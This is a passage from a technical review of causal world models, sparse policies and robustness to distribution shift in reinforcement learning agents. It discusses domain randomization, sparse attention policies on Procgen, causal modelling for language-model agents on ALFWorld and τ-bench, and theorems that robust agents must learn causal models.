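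This is the most direct evidence covered here that a learned graph can help an agent's policy survive a changed correlation. But the exchange in step 2 breaks correlations between state variables, the same change the test environments make. With strong random noise in the Lift task, RSC-SAC scored 0.44 and plain SAC 0.46. Ding and colleagues also used only low-dimensional states, and they didn't compare the learned graph with a true one in their main experiments.

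### Varied data, ensembles and large dense models

The seven baselines do not include the simpler remedy of training the agent in environments where the correlation itself varies. Roboticists often do this through domain randomization, in which the simulator draws new values for properties such as mass, sensor noise or lighting at the start of each episode. According to *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (2025), the trained policy should work in a new environment if the randomized range covers that environment's properties.

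Randomization can remove a spurious correlation without a graph. If the simulator moves the gauge independently of the lever, even a dense model learns to ignore the gauge. But someone has to know to vary the gauge, and the dense model may still fail at readings outside the randomized range, while a model with a correct graph is unaffected by any reading.

Randomization also hurts performance when the best action depends on the hidden property, because the agent learns each action's average value over all the randomized environments. Suppose a floor is slippery or rough with equal probability. A gentle push earns 1 on the slippery floor and 0 on the rough one, a hard push earns 0 and 0.8, and a medium push earns 0.6 on both. The averages are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.6, so an agent that can't tell the floors apart chooses the medium push. An agent that can identify the floor, as AdaRL tries to do with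 its change vector, would average 0.9.

Recent experiments support parts of this argument, but none compares the approaches adequately. *GzDRL* (2026) trained two agents to balance a pendulum with a flying robot, one with fixed dynamics and one with the robot's mass, inertia and motor delays varied by up to 10% in either direction. Over 1,000 test episodes with randomized dynamics, the agent trained with variation earned an average reward of 643 and the other earned 440, although the spread between episodes was large. The comparison did not include a causal method.

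*Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (2025) compares causal structure learning with randomization in robots that copy demonstrations. It studies causal confusion, in which a robot bases its actions on something that happened to accompany the right action in the demonstrations. Outside the training conditions, the plain policy's success rate fell from 0.89 to 0.23, while the causal version's fell from 0.96 to 0.88. The results with randomization depended on how close the randomized conditions were to the test conditions. The causal version was competitive with the best randomized policies and used much less data. This is evidence for causal structure in general, but the robots learned by imitation, so the result can't show what a dynamics graph adds to reinforcement learning.

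*CSWAM* (2026) is a "world action model", which combines a prediction of the scene with a choice of robot actions. Its design emphasises causally relevant features, but it does not learn a dynamics graph. When the demonstrations contained only clean scenes, CSWAM succeeded in 43.9% of trials on average, compared with 32.8% for a similar model, FastWAM. When the demonstrations included randomized scenes, CSWAM reached 94.5%, only 2.6 points ahead of FastWAM. Its advantage was smaller with more varied data, as it was for CAIAC and FOCUS, but the two CSWAM experiments differ in other ways, so the figures don't isolate the effect of variety.

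The earlier cases offer only partial comparisons. AdaRL's lead over a single pooled model came mostly from its change vector, not its masks. CoDA beat an ensemble on Pong, but the physics did not change in that test. FIOC-WM did slightly worse than the dense world model TD-MPC2 on objects with new attributes. The image-based CausalDreamer beat the large pretrained model it was built on when backgrounds changed, but not when a maze's layout changed.

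A limited search up to October 2026 found no study that compares a learned dynamics graph with domain randomization, an ensemble and a large dense world model on the same tasks with the same amount of data. Such a study would have to vary both the irrelevant inputs and a real mechanism, since a graph has its clearest advantage when only irrelevant inputs change. Without one, it is unclear whether learning the graph is a better use of effort than collecting more varied data.

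### Sparse policies in video games

An agent can also apply sparsity directly to its choice of action, without a dynamics model. In *Sparse Masked Attention Policies for Reliable Generalization*, Horsch, Engwegen and colleagues (2026) point out a weakness in methods that hide irrelevant parts of the input. The function that decides what to hide is usually a network that sees the whole input, so it may fail in unfamiliar states. FCDL had this problem when noise in irrelevant variables caused it to assign a state to the wrong region.

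This method therefore adapts SPARTAN's gates. In the first layer, the gate between two tokens depends only on those two, so an unusual third token can't open or close it. Later gates may depend on more of the input, but only through the connections that earlier gates left open. SPARTAN keeps prediction error below a target, whereas this method targets sparsity by minimising the squared difference between the share of open paths and a chosen share, usually 5%.

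The experiments used ten games from Procgen, which generates levels automatically. Each agent trained on 200 levels for 25 million steps and then played 100 new levels. The table gives scores for six of the games, averaged over ten runs. The dense policy uses attention without gates.

| Game | Dense, training levels | Dense, new levels | Sparse, training levels | Sparse, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
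| Dodgeball | 5.33 | 3.85 | 13.24 | 10.95 |
| Bigfish | 14.42 | 11.32 | 26.51 | 21.61 |
| Chaser | 3.19 | 2.71 | 9.33 | 8.73 |
| Heist | 6.46 | 2.62 | 8.36 | 4.12 |
| Coinrun | 9.68 | 8.42 | 9.51 | 8.84 |
| Maze | 5.78 | 4.88 | 9.77 | 5.41 |

The sparse policy had a higher average score than the dense one on new levels in all ten games, though the lead was small in some. An ordinary image network without attention matched the sparse policy on Coinrun. Horsch and colleagues attribute the small gain in Maze to the agent having to look at nearly the whole maze to find its way.

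Much of the gain came from learning the training levels better. In Bigfish, the sparse policy's scores were almost twice as high as the dense policy's, but it kept a similar share of its score on new levels (82% against 79%). In Maze, it kept a smaller share than the dense policy (55% against 84%). As in Bigfish, the sparse structure in BECAUSE and FIOC-WM raised performance without much reducing the share lost under shift.

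New levels change the layout, colours and obstacles but not the rules of the game. The experiments show that a policy can benefit from ignoring most of its input, but they provide no evidence about whether a model of the game's dynamics should be sparse.

### Language-model agents that use software tools

Causal world models may also help agents built on language models, which increasingly act through software such as payment or booking systems. *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents* (Song and Cai, 2027) treats each system as a module with its own state. An edge means that one module directly affects another, as when a payment update affects the shipment.

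Song and Cai prove that if a hidden confounder influenced both the recorded actions and their outcomes, a model trained on those recordings keeps a positive error when the agent acts, however much recorded data it has. In their simulated system, this model's error rose from 0.043 with no hidden influence to 16.3 with a strong one, while the error of a model given the true causal structure stayed at about 0.040. Knowing the true structure gave almost no advantage when there was no hidden influence.

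Causal Compose looks for edges by recording what happens in other modules after an agent acts on one. Its guarantee of finding every real edge assumes that each trial on a real edge detects the effect with at least some fixed probability. If there are 20 real edges and that probability is 0.2, about 30 trials per edge are enough to find all of them 95% of the time. The guarantee doesn't cover false edges. The formal rule keeps an edge after a single successful trial, so if a coincidence looked like an effect in 5% of trials, 30 trials would have a 79% chance of adding the false edge. The full procedure also checks whether the direction and delay of the response are consistent, which should remove some of these errors.

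Causal Compose then predicts the effects of each action that the language model proposes. It asks for a revision if a prerequisite is missing or the predicted effects conflict, and compares the prediction with what happened. These are the success rates, in percent, on ALFWorld (household tasks described in text) and on the retail and airline parts of τ-bench (customer service with software tools):

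| | ALFWorld | Retail | Airline |
|---|---|---|---|
| No world model | 41.8 | 38.1 | 18.2 |
| Model of recorded sequences | 37.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| True causal graph | 42.5 | 52.4 | 23.8 |
| Causal Compose | 49.6 | 54.9 | 39.1 |

The true graph alone hardly helped on ALFWorld, and on airline tasks it did worse than the model without causal structure. Causal Compose did better than the true graph on all three, probably because it also checks and revises actions. In a separate τ-bench test, highlighting the current goal without changing either graph raised success from 45% to 75% for an agent with the true graph and from 45% to 60% for one with a discovered graph. An agent can evidently have the right causal information and fail to use it.

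Song and Cai advise treating results without confidence intervals as diagnostic comparisons. ALFWorld has 134 tasks, so if the runs were independent, the lead of about 8 points over using no world model would be little more than one standard error. The benchmarks don't include a controlled distribution shift, so the gains are in ordinary task success.

### What a robust agent must know

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, ask instead what can be inferred about an agent that already does well under many shifts. Their theorems concern one decision and the variables that determine how good it is. Regret is the expected reward an agent loses compared with the best policy. The shifts are local interventions, which change one variable's value by a rule that ignores all the others, such as fixing it, adding 2 to it or reversing it. A mixture applies each of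 several interventions with a given probability.

For almost all environments that meet the assumptions, the optimal policies under every mixture of local interventions determine the causal graph and the probabilities of all the variables that influence the reward. A second theorem covers imperfect agents, whose regret is at most δ under every shift. Their policies determine an approximate model, which may lack weak causal links. Its error grows in proportion to δ when δ is small.

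A version of the lever and gauge example shows how an agent's behaviour can reveal its model. The agent earns 1 for correctly predicting whether a door will be open, and it knows which interventions are in force. Suppose that forcing the lever up opens the door with probability 0.8, and that a second intervention shuts the door with probability q, whatever the lever does. The door is then open with probability 0.8 × (1 − q). An optimal agent switches its prediction from "open" to "closed" when this falls to 0.5, at q = 0.375. Somebody who sees only the value of q at which the agent switches can therefore calculate the original probability as 0.5 / (1 − 0.375) = 0.8. Repeating the procedure with the lever forced down, and then with the gauge forced up or down, would show that the lever affects the door and the gauge doesn't.

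If the agent may have a regret of up to 0.1, it can change its prediction at any q between 0.31 and 0.44. An observer who sees the agent change its prediction at q = 0.375 knows only that the probability lies between 0.45 / 0.625 = 0.72 and 0.55 / 0.625 = 0.88. A lever that changed the door's chances by two percentage points could go undetected.

The result depends on strong assumptions:

- The agent's decision doesn't affect any variable that influences the reward. This holds for predicting the door's position but not for pushing the door, so the theorems don't cover the usual reinforcement learning problem, in which actions change the state. Richens and Everitt expect that the result extends to such problems. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) cites a later paper whose title claims this extension.
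- The best decision differs under at least two distributions of the environment. Otherwise one fixed policy could be optimal everywhere, and the agent would not have to know anything.
- The variables include every common cause, though the agent need not observe them all.
- The agent has low regret under interventions on all of these variables, including unobserved ones, and without retraining.

None of the agents in this comparison has shown close to the robustness that the last condition requires. For instance, Ding and colleagues tested each agent on one changed correlation per task. Richens and Everitt expect robustness to fewer shifts to reveal less of the causal model.

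The theorems also don't show that an agent needs an explicit graph. Richens and Everitt call a robust policy "informationally equivalent" to a causal model, meaning that an observer could reconstruct the model from the policy's responses to shifts. A dense network with no separate representation of edges could have such a policy. The result applies to any architecture and training method, so it isn't a reason to prefer one over another.

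The theorems also don't show that building a graph into an agent makes robustness easier to achieve. A sparsity penalty might help an agent find the right model from less data, or it might remove a rare but necessary edge, as it did in CDL's manipulation task. Only experiments can settle which effect is larger. The theorems do imply that if the training data can't distinguish two causal models, as when the lever and the gauge always agree, no learning method can use those data alone to guarantee low regret under every shift, whether its model is dense or sparse.

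A third theorem is the best argument for having an accurate causal model. The correct graph and probabilities are enough to derive an optimal policy for any known intervention and any reward that depends on the modelled variables. Small errors in the probabilities cause proportionally small regret. An explicit model may also help when the shift is unknown. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* represents shifts as interventions on a causal model and lets the agent plan while it estimates the current state and which shift has occurred. Both results assume an accurate model, including probabilities for states the agent has rarely visited, but a learned graph supplies only the edges.
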